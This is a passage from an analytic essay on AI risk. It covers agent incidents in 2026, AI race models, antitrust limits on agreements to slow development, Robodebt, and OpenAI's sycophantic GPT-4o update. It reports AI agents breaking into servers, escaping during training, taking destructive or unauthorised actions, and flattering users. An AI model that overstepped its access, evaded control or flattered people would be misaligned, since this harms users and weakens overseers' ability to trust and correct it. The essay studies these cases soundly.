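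The incidents of 2026 answer part of the objection. Hugging Face's servers were real, and so were the credentials. Nobody had written a plot that led to them, and OpenAI had not built the research model to demonstrate bad behaviour. The September task was mundane. The agents in July may still have been imitating stories about machine uprisings, since they called themselves a "collective". The break-in at Hugging Face would have been just as real, but the explanation would matter for predicting the next incident, because behaviour that comes from playing a part should change a great deal when developers change the setting. The sharp fall that OpenAI measured under its product's instructions fits that explanation, although it also fits a model that follows clear rules when it has them.

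The complaint that the evidence is anecdotal is also weaker now. Vaid registered the experiments in advance and compared groups that differed only in what the agents had seen, which is the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Their warning about using human terms still applies. The 2026 evidence is good on what agents do when they are stuck, but much weaker on whether any has a goal that outlasts its task. Both escapes at OpenAI happened during training or testing, so a sceptic could say that agents in ordinary use behave differently.

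Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents misbehaving in ordinary use. An AI classifier labelled 17% of them as involving destructive actions and 7% as involving unauthorised access. It rated the harm as negligible or minor in 79% of the reports and as severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 121 of them (3.4%). Nobody has verified the reports, and some may describe a user's own mistake. We also can't turn them into a rate without knowing how many sessions went well. Still, they suggest that agents sometimes overstep even when researchers haven't set them up to do it.

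## How far do profit and competition explain the danger?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a company that competes with several others for customers and investors. Many critics of the industry think that this competition, and the pursuit of profit behind it, is the real danger. This is a form of the amplifier view that places the failure in the rules of the market, since a company can compete hard, obey every law and still contribute to a bad outcome.

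### Are fears of AI really fears of capitalism?

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and might keep improving itself until it had covered the Earth in strawberry fields, killing everyone as a side effect. Chiang thought this machine behaved like a technology company, which pursues one goal, grows as fast as it can and ignores the damage. He had wondered why a machine that could solve problems beyond any human couldn't ask whether its plan was a good idea, as most adults do. He concluded that corporations already lack this insight. Their managers are capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

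Chiang thought fears of AI were probably sincere, and he rejected the theory that technology companies spread them to distract people from the companies' own conduct. He thought the fears came from people who could not conceive of moderation as a virtue.

He made a broader claim in a 2021 interview reproduced in The Ezra Klein Show's *Ted Chiang* (2022). Most fears about AI, he said, "are best understood as fears about capitalism", and so are most fears about technology in general. He asked listeners to imagine the whole world run like Denmark, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would worry much less about a new technology there, because now they mostly fear that companies will use it to cut jobs and make life harder. He conceded that not every technology would become benign, but thought people could at least judge a technology's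 merits separately from what corporations would do with it.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had already replied to the first essay. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Alexander, 2018) agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines would both relentlessly optimise for one thing and disregard whatever else people value, even if they knew about it. Facebook's staff, for instance, know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it.

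Alexander objected to using this likeness as evidence that the machines are imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he argued, but that doesn't mean engineers will never build one. He also distrusted explanations based on projection, in which people unconsciously attribute their own faults to others. He had known amateur therapists to explain away a patient's fear that her husband hated their children, only to learn that the husband was abusing them. Alexander also traced the theory of dangerous AI to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rather than to Silicon Valley, whose billionaires took it up later.

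Alexander's reply defeats the argument from resemblance. If anything, the resemblance supports the other side. Companies full of decent people can pursue a number at the expense of everything else, so it is less surprising that a machine might. Alexander doesn't try to show that superintelligent AI would be dangerous, and, as several commenters pointed out, the reply doesn't answer Chiang's criticism of corporations. Nor does it refute the 2021 claim, at least as a description of what most people fear. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI, for example, is afraid of an employer's decision. But even if most fears of AI are about capitalism, the rest may still be justified.

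Chiang eventually argued against the danger directly. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an article in which Chiang disputed that AI programs would design better and better versions of themselves. In the interview he called existing software simpler than an amoeba and expected it to advance gradually, through the level of an ant, a mouse and a dog. That forecast now looks wrong, since agents could carry out research projects by September 2026. His remark about insight looks little better, because many of the agents in the July attack could evidently recognise a bad idea and still did not stop. Chiang might fairly answer that they were built by the kind of company he had described.

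### The argument in 2026

Writers on the left now disagree about whether to believe the warnings. On 16 September 2026, the magazine Jacobin published Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which argues that talk of extinction advertises the product and distracts from the damage AI already does. The next day it published Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which argues that the dangers are too serious for the left to ignore. Seymour may be right about the advertising, but a warning that helps sell a product can still be true.

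Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, try to sort complaints about AI into these two kinds. They call it a technological problem when an AI system mixes up facts or falls for a stupid trick. They count who benefits from AI, who pays for its electricity and whether developers take publishers' work without paying as capitalism problems. Their main example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give the doctor more time to listen to each patient, or managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software would be the same either way, so the outcome depends on market incentives.

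The example works well because the assistant has no aims of its own. Suppose it sometimes fails to open a patient's test results and makes up plausible ones. Both practices would have the same technological problem, but a doctor with time to spare is more likely to notice the made-up results than one with five times as many patients. The harm would depend on both the fault and the management, much as it did in the hypothetical benefits office. Sanders and Schneier accept that the two kinds of problem are related. They even count flattery by chatbots as a technological problem, though they blame it on developers' choice to please users.

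The media scholar Nick Couldry goes further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026). Unlike Chiang in 2017, Couldry takes the technical fears seriously. He accepts that developers are losing the ability to check what values guide their models, and thinks this should be enough to make them stop. He explains why they continue by citing Pachocki's remark that letting AI improve itself is the only way to stay at the frontier. Couldry concludes that when companies develop such powerful computation almost entirely for economic ends, a profound misalignment with human life is inevitable.

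This explains well why a worried company carries on, but it is less convincing as an explanation of everything. A government laboratory, for example, could appeal to defence just as Pachocki does. Couldry's economic ends include national competition as well as corporate profit, but if capitalism covers every rivalry between states, the claim becomes hard to test. Couldry also mentions that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release. He doubts that a company would do the same under greater pressure, for instance just before Anthropic's proposed $2 trillion stock market flotation. He may be right, but OpenAI's decision shows that a company can resist commercial pressure.

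The economist Maximilian Kasy gives the most precise version of this argument in *The Political Economy of AI* (2024). In his account, AI systems maximise a measurable objective, and whoever controls the "means of prediction", mainly data and computing infrastructure, can choose that objective. A social network that maximises ad clicks may harm teenagers' mental health, but its algorithm is doing what the company wanted. Kasy therefore argues that the alignment problem is in many cases a conflict between the people who set the objective and everyone else. He thinks appeals to corporate ethics will achieve little unless unions, journalists, courts and regulators make better behaviour profitable, and he wants the people these systems affect to have a democratic say in choosing the objectives.

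Kasy also identifies a problem that democracy would not solve. An algorithm ignores any consequence that nobody can measure, and the better it maximises what people do measure, the worse this neglect becomes. He gives the example of schools that pay teachers by test results, which leads them to teach to the test. Another example is an employment agency that uses AI to raise the share of its proposed matches that end in a job. If job seekers face penalties for refusing, the system may push them into work far below their skills. This can happen even if the agency makes no profit. Kasy argues that better engineering cannot overcome this limit either, so some powerful systems should not be deployed at all.

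### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled how competition affects safety. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

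The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference. Each team's payoff depends on what happens:

| Outcome | Payoff to the team |
|---|---|
| Its own AI works | 1 |
| A rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a disaster | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

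Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. When both choose the same level of safety, each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of the rival is worth s × e on average, so the team gains about ε × s × e/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the chance of disaster is now higher by ε, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost are equal when:

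s = μ/(2e)

At this point, called a Nash equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing its own choice. (If μ is at least 2e, cutting corners never pays and both teams choose complete safety.)

If μ and e are both 1, the formula gives s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams start at a safety level of 0.8, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains about 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 and loses 0.005, so it cuts, and its rival does the same. They keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain has fallen to 0.005, the same as the loss.

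Both teams would do better if both chose complete safety. Each would then expect a payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.25 in equilibrium, where each team wins half the time and the winner's AI works half the time. But if they agreed to complete safety and one team secretly lowered its safety level to 0.8, its expected payoff would rise to about 0.54, so an agreement needs some way to detect cheating.

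The formulas for other cases give these chances of disaster, again with μ at 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this table, more teams and greater enmity both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

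*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep developing AI until they decide to stop. It opens with an exchange from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

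In the new model, once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other does. If each can see at once when its rival stops, and both know the other is rational, they stop by a definite point. If that news travels too slowly, or each thinks the other is probably a fanatic that will never stop, both may race on until disaster is certain. So although knowing a rival's abilities can be dangerous, knowing quickly that it has stopped usually helps. The exception is at middling levels of trust, where faster news can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

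Fudenberg and Koh's model also helps separate the effect of profit from that of competition. In it, even a monopolist develops the technology until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk. Competition can only make firms continue for longer.

Researchers disagree about how strong the pressure to race is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the players race however large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual premise that racing is in each side's interest, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

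### What the race takes for granted

Competition explains how much the teams skimp on safety, but not why doing so is dangerous. Companies racing to release phone games also skip a lot of testing, but a game crash doesn't kill anyone. Armstrong and colleagues assume that disaster becomes more likely as the winning team takes fewer precautions. Whether that is true of AI, and how steeply the risk rises, are technical questions.

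They also assume that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. Bensinger and colleagues would deny this, because they think nobody yet knows how to give a very capable system the right goals. The model can reflect their view if we suppose that, even with every known precaution, the AI works only 60% of the time, so that the winner's chance of success is 0.6 × s. The gain and the loss from cutting corners shrink by the same proportion, so two teams with μ and e at 1 still choose s = 0.5. The chance of disaster is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. If the teams stopped competing and took every precaution, it would still be 40%.

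That 40% belongs to A, the harm that remains when people do everything they know how to do. But ending the race could reduce A indirectly, because teams without close rivals would be freer to wait until somebody discovers a better precaution. People who think the danger originates in the machine therefore have as much reason to worry about competition as critics of capitalism do.

### Would a different economic system remove the danger?

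The racing model doesn't include money. Enmity could come from a desire for profit, fear of a hostile government, or scientific vanity. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the firms in their model could equally be countries, such as the United States and China. Distrust might lead even two countries like Denmark to race, and a binding agreement might keep two profit-seeking companies from racing.

We can get some evidence by comparing developers with different incentives. Sanders and Schneier describe three:

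| Developers | Main incentive | How they develop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading US laboratories | Return for investors | Repeatedly train new frontier models at enormous cost and use them almost everywhere |
| Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download | Wide use of their models and perhaps national influence, with state encouragement | Give away smaller, cheaper models, some of which run on personal computers |
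| Swiss public institutions that built the model Apertus | A public good | Train on licensed data, using existing public computers and hydropower |

The comparison supports Chiang on several points. The technology doesn't require developers to retrain their models constantly at the largest possible scale, or to run one on every web search. Profit is a good explanation of why American companies do these things, and how quickly. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of profit, because the Chinese developers include large technology companies, and American restrictions on advanced chips give them another reason to build efficient models.

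Profit is a poor explanation of why a trained system's goals generalise badly. The CoinRun system learned the wrong goal although no company was rushing to sell it, and the same can happen whoever pays for the training. Apertus is also a neural network, and public ownership alone would not let its developers predict which patterns in its training will fail to hold later.

We also don't know whether Apertus behaves better than its commercial rivals when it can't complete a task. Sanders and Schneier compare costs, data and openness, but not how often each kind of model pursues an aim that nobody gave it. To find out, researchers could give all three kinds the same impossible tasks, using models of similar ability, because a weaker model might stay in its sandbox only because it couldn't get out.

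Every model in Gray Swan's table of cheating rates came from an American company that wants to make money, so that shared motive cannot explain why the rates differ so much. But Lewontin's warning applies here, because the table includes no developer without the motive. The figures therefore don't show that profit is unimportant.

Profit can also make AI safer when the customer suffers from the fault. A business that loses a shared file through an agent's mistake will complain or buy another product. Sanders and Schneier credit the largest developers with making their systems better at staying within their guardrails. The incentive is much weaker when the damage falls on outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face. Regulation or legal liability could strengthen it, but neither can make a company fix a fault that nobody yet knows how to fix.

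Socialists have sometimes overlooked this limit. The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* criticises them for treating technology as neutral and assuming it will serve the common good once better institutions control it. A new owner could train an AI model more slowly, test it for longer and keep it out of places where it does harm. These are large improvements, and in the racing model they might cut the chance of disaster from 70% to 40%. But the owner would still have no reliable way to choose which goals the AI model learns.

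### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Sanders and Schneier end their essay by calling for strict antitrust enforcement, higher taxes on profits and a duty on companies to serve more people than their majority shareholders. They don't want to slow AI down, and they regard pledges to scale back as futile, given China's success with open models. In the racing model, both teams would gain from an agreement to be careful, which is a reason for more cooperation. But in the United States, rivals that make agreements with each other risk breaking antitrust law, which exists to keep them competing.

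On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing progress so that safety measures could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, agreed the same day, as did Hassabis. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs claim that the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent other subscribers across the country.

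The plaintiffs allege that the coordination began earlier. They cite a statement that senior employees of several laboratories signed in July. It acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research. The plaintiffs would have to show that the executives made a deal, since executives can publicly agree with an essay without making one.

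They object to rivals deciding together to slow down, because they think a competitive market produces more responsibility than private agreements do. They don't object to a company that slows down on its own, or to companies that ask Congress for rules or an exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements.

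They have good reason to be suspicious. Companies that want to charge more for less have a motive to call it safety, and a court can't easily tell that from real safety work. But in the racing model, a company may achieve little by slowing down alone. If one of the two teams at s = 0.5 switches to complete safety while the other carries on, the careful team's chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, while the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to about 44%.

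Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for one. Huamani reports that the waiver looked unlikely. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, and President Trump had rejected calls for regulation. His administration also wants American laboratories to stay ahead of China, and no Chinese developers were among the companies that had agreed with Amodei.

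## What difference do decisions about deployment make?

Even if rival companies can't agree to slow down together, each still decides when a system is ready and who will check its work. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme used a simple calculation, and it harmed people for more than four years. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, which nobody had planned, and began withdrawing it four days later. In both cases people had a chance to stop the harm before it started.

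### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment benefit every fortnight. Recipients report what they earned in those two weeks, and the payment falls as their earnings rise. The tax office records each person's income for the whole year. Robodebt compared the two records. If they didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, such as old payslips, a computer typically spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, which officials called income averaging.

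Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above $100. (The real rules are more complicated.) A woman works for half the year, earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly claims $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in all. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight, and the computer applies that average even to the fortnights when she had no work. Someone earning $1,000 is entitled to $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50. The computer therefore calculates that she should have received 13 × $50 = $650 and bills her for the other $5,850, although she owes nothing.

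These errors nearly always hurt the recipient. People claim benefits when they earn least, so spreading their income evenly assigns earnings to those fortnights and makes it look as if they were overpaid. Averaging works for people with steady pay, but casual workers and people between jobs are more likely to need the benefit.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the scheme to a proposal by the Department of Human Services. The Minister for Social Services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015. The scheme aimed to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11, so some recipients had to look for payslips more than five years old.

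In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that the law required a person's actual income for each fortnight, and that averaging income would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet said no legislation was needed. An outside law firm also advised against averaging in 2018, and the department left that advice in draft. Tribunals repeatedly ruled against averaged debts, but according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the scheme continued until 2019.

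The government also removed a human check. Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years and had usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer would ask for payslips and could contact the employer. From 2016 an online system left most of that work to recipients. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

Mortgage Business reports that between July 2015 and November 2019 the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or around A$4,000 each. APRA (2024), Australia's prudential regulator, recounts that in 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised. Morrison had put the scheme forward when he was Minister for Social Services.

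The commission's report, which Holmes delivered in July 2023, found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. Holmes's preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rushed launch, public servants who went to great lengths to please ministers looking for savings, and "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

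A clerk with a calculator could have done everything the software did, and officials had occasionally averaged incomes before 2015, so some of the harm could have happened without automation. But at the old rate the department would have opened about 90,000 cases in those four and a half years, and an officer would have looked for payslips in many of them. In the amplifier view's formula, F was large, automation made k much larger, and A was close to zero. If the government had followed its own lawyers' advice, it could have run the same computers without raising any debts based on averaged income.

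### A Dutch comparison

The Dutch tax authority ruined families over childcare benefits during the same period, using more complex software. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score claims for risk. Amnesty International's 2021 investigation found that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials who checked high-scoring claims by hand received no explanation of the scores.

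The model influenced which parents the authority investigated, but it didn't set the penalty. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which could mean repaying tens of thousands of euros. The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

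Without the model, officials would have selected families in some other way, and the rule would still have ruined many of them, though probably a different mix. Machine learning therefore contributed more to the harm here than in Robodebt. But people chose to let the model use nationality, and they could have removed that input.

### The flattering update

In April 2025 about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI began releasing a new version of its main model, GPT-4o, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users and flatter them. It also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

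OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. In post-training, several signals reward the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

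An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 0.725 to 0.60. If a second change favours flattery just as strongly and has the same weight, the main signal makes up only half of the total, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Engineers who tested either change alone would find nothing wrong, so the model could end up flattering users without anyone having decided that it should.

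OpenAI then had to decide whether to release the new version. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users, but this problem came from the model's ordinary behaviour. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' doubts because the test results and user feedback were good, and later called this "the wrong call".

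By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The release was a failure even by the narrow definition, which asks what people could have known and done beforehand. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers had published tests for it by 2023. An existing test might still have missed the problem. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier work mostly measured whether a model agreed with explicit claims, such as a false statement about geography. A model could pass such a test and still tell an angry user to send the email.

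But OpenAI's failure explains why the flattery reached the public better than it explains why the model flattered users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". "Goals" may be too strong, since a learned habit of agreeing would produce the same answers. Either way, the model, unlike Robodebt's formula, behaved differently from what its developers had written down.

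### What sycophancy does to people

The rollback returned users to a more balanced version of GPT-4o, but sycophancy extended beyond that update. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 11,587 prompts. They measured how often each model endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

The researchers took one set of prompts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed the user 47% of the time when prompts described potentially harmful acts, including deception and forgery. Across all prompts, the researchers report that the models affirmed users 49% more often than people did on average. The separate rates are easier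 to interpret, because the researchers had chosen only Reddit posts where the human rate was zero.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read either a sycophantic reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set either to support them or to challenge them.

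| Outcome | Imagined quarrels | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly participants felt they were in the right | Up 43% to 62% with the sycophantic reply | Up 25% |
| Willingness to apologise or repair the relationship | Down 21% to 28% | Down 10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference to their judgements. Telling them that the reply came from an AI made no significant difference either, so warning labels may do little good.

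These results help explain why OpenAI's trial with users was misleading. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and said they were 13% more likely to return to whoever had given them. A company should therefore expect users to approve of a flattering model, and training on their feedback will make the model more flattering. The company also has a commercial reason not to fix the problem.

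Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to take neutral replies as support. Their experiments therefore don't show that chatbots make people worse than they would be with no advice, and some of the gap may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The researchers also measured intentions after a single conversation, and developers have since replaced most of the models. Still, models from seven separately run developers had the same fault, which suggests that it comes partly from training methods they share. Careful release decisions can limit the fault, but developers have to change the training to remove it.

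### The lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into despair (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They also object to a deployment decision. According to the complaint, OpenAI had technology that could detect and stop dangerous conversations but used it to block requests for copyrighted material, not conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

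OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both sides could be right about the transcripts, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and encourage despair in the same conversation.

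Raine died two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update that people often connect with his case, so his parents' claims concern earlier versions of GPT-4o. In seven further suits in November 2025, plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, according to Fortune (2025). Four of the people involved in these suits had died by suicide.

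California has since brought such cases together before one court in San Francisco. There were 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the judge appointed lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. The families do not yet know whether OpenAI will be held legally responsible. A related case, over a man who killed his mother and then himself, is proceeding in federal court.

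State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the eight states mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependence. OpenAI answered that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

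These are all allegations and replies. OpenAI has admitted that releasing a sycophantic model in April 2025 was a mistake. It hasn't admitted causing a death, and experiments on whether people apologise after a quarrel can't establish that it caused one.

The number of cases can't establish that ChatGPT causes suicides either. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, around 45,000 of 500 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. If it raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about 450 more deaths, too few to detect in the total. To judge a single case, a court has to ask what would probably have happened if the chatbot had ended the conversation or called for help, and also if there had been no chatbot.

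### A written rule and a learned habit

| | Robodebt | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Ministers and senior officials | OpenAI, in a routine product launch |
| What did they know? | Government lawyers had advised that averaging needed new legislation | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy |
| What did the system contribute? | Volume and speed, applied to an error in a human rule | The flattery itself, which it had learned from its rewards |
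| What would have happened without it? | Officials might have raised some of the same debts by hand | Users would have kept a less sycophantic version |
| How long did it last? | About four and a half years | About five days, including the rollback |

Robodebt's formula worked exactly as officials specified. Anyone who knew the rule could work out a recipient's false debt in advance, and the scheme's critics did. But GPT-4o's developers could find its flattery only by testing the model, and tests catch only the problems somebody thought to look for. OpenAI has since promised to treat bad behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch, and to add a trial phase for volunteers, but it admits that its tests will not catch everything.

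Better decisions about deployment would have prevented nearly all the harm from Robodebt and most of the extra harm from the GPT-4o update. They would not have removed the milder sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues found in every developer's models. Developers can now measure this sycophancy, so some of it may remain because they choose to tolerate it.

OpenAI corrected its fault much faster than the government corrected Robodebt's, even though OpenAI's was harder to foresee. OpenAI had the old version ready, and millions of users could compare their experiences in public. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately, and many assumed that they had made a mistake. Cancelling the scheme also meant giving up savings that the government had already counted in its budget. A developer can reverse a bad release quickly only if it notices the fault, has something safer to go back to, and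 still controls the system. Bensinger and colleagues doubt that anyone would still control a far more capable system.

### How automation changes a bad decision

Automation can make a bad decision financially worthwhile. Suppose an officer needs A$100 worth of time to check a mismatch properly, and one mismatch in ten turns out to be a real debt of A$600. Checking 1,000 mismatches costs A$100,000 and recovers A$60,000, so a sensible department wouldn't check them. If a computer can send a letter for A$1 and treat silence as an admission, the same 1,000 cases cost A$1,000. The department collects the A$60,000, plus whatever the other 900 people pay without owing it. Recipients now have to do the checking, and they are worse placed to do it than the officer was.

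Low cost makes it easier to use a system at scale, and scale combined with speed leaves less time to notice a mistake. At its peak, Robodebt opened as many cases in a week as officials had once opened in a year. OpenAI's update reached its whole audience in two days, before the company had finished monitoring how people responded. A slower release to 1% of users would still have reached about 5 million people a week, but OpenAI could have stopped there. It had already run a small trial, but that isn't enough if the company measures only whether users are pleased.

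Automated decisions are also uniform. If 100 caseworkers each have a 5% chance of misreading a rule, on average five of them will get it wrong, and a claimant can point to a neighbour in the same position who got a different answer. A single program with the same 5% chance of error will usually apply the rule correctly, but if it misreads the rule, it harms every claimant the rule affects and leaves them no correct decision to compare with their own. The expected number of victims is the same, but the program's mistakes are rarer, much larger and harder to see from inside. They can also be easier to correct. Because Robodebt had treated so many people in the same way, the government could identify the debts based on averaged income and cancel them together.

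The loss of staff may matter most. Raising unlawful debts by hand takes hundreds of officers, any of whom might refuse, complain or quietly ask for a payslip to check the debt. An automated department needs far fewer people to cooperate. Some of Robodebt's remaining staff did object. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who later gave evidence to the Royal Commission, warned senior officials that the department was raising debts people didn't owe, but the department continued.

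A human check works only if the people doing it have enough information to spot a mistake and enough authority to stop the system. Dutch officials reviewed the high-scoring claims without knowing why the model had chosen them, and OpenAI's testers noticed something odd but had no measurement to weigh against the good results.

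## Could AI bring about a catastrophe by amplifying human failures alone?

On the amplifier view, AI could bring about a catastrophe without having goals of its own. The view sets no limit on how far a technology can multiply human failures, and those failures include terrorism, tyranny and war. The harm could therefore be much worse than in cases such as Robodebt, whose unlawful debts the Australian government eventually cancelled, or OpenAI's flattering model, which the company withdrew within days.

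The lack of a limit doesn't show that a catastrophe will happen. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent disaster needs its own argument. Someone who predicts extinction must explain why nobody would stop the disaster in time and why no group of survivors could adapt. They apply the same standard to a permanent collapse of civilisation and to a permanent loss of human influence. A catastrophe can also be less severe than these three outcomes, such as mass death from which humanity recovers. Grey and Segerie set the threshold for a catastrophe of this kind at the death of roughly 10% of the world's population.

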